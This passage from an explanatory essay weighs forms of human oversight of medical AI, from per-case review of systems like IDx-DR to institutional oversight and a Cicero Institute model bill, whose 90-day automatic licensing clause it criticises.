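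However, a reviewer who sees the same data as a more accurate system may make its decisions worse, and her review costs money and takes time even if she changes nothing. If a specialist had to read every retinal photograph that IDx-DR grades, for example, the software would lose most of its purpose. A careless review can be worse than none if it reassures everyone else. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter criticises people who think they no longer have to worry about AI once a human looks over it. The reviewer also becomes the obvious person to sue, so the vendor has less reason to fix the software.

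Some critics would therefore check the system as a whole. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* supports the researcher Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval. This approach is well suited to catching errors that appear only across thousands of patients, such as the bias in the software that predicted costs. It is less suited to protecting an unusual patient whose problem nobody anticipated, so it can't replace individual review in every case.

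A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, would go much further and let states license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI without supervision of each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The performance standard is sensible, and the bill recognises a provider–patient relationship between the service and a patient who relies on it, which could make it easier to hold the company responsible. But if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive its provisional licence on the basis of its own sworn statement. A state with too few staff to examine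 the evidence would therefore license the AI without reviewing that evidence.
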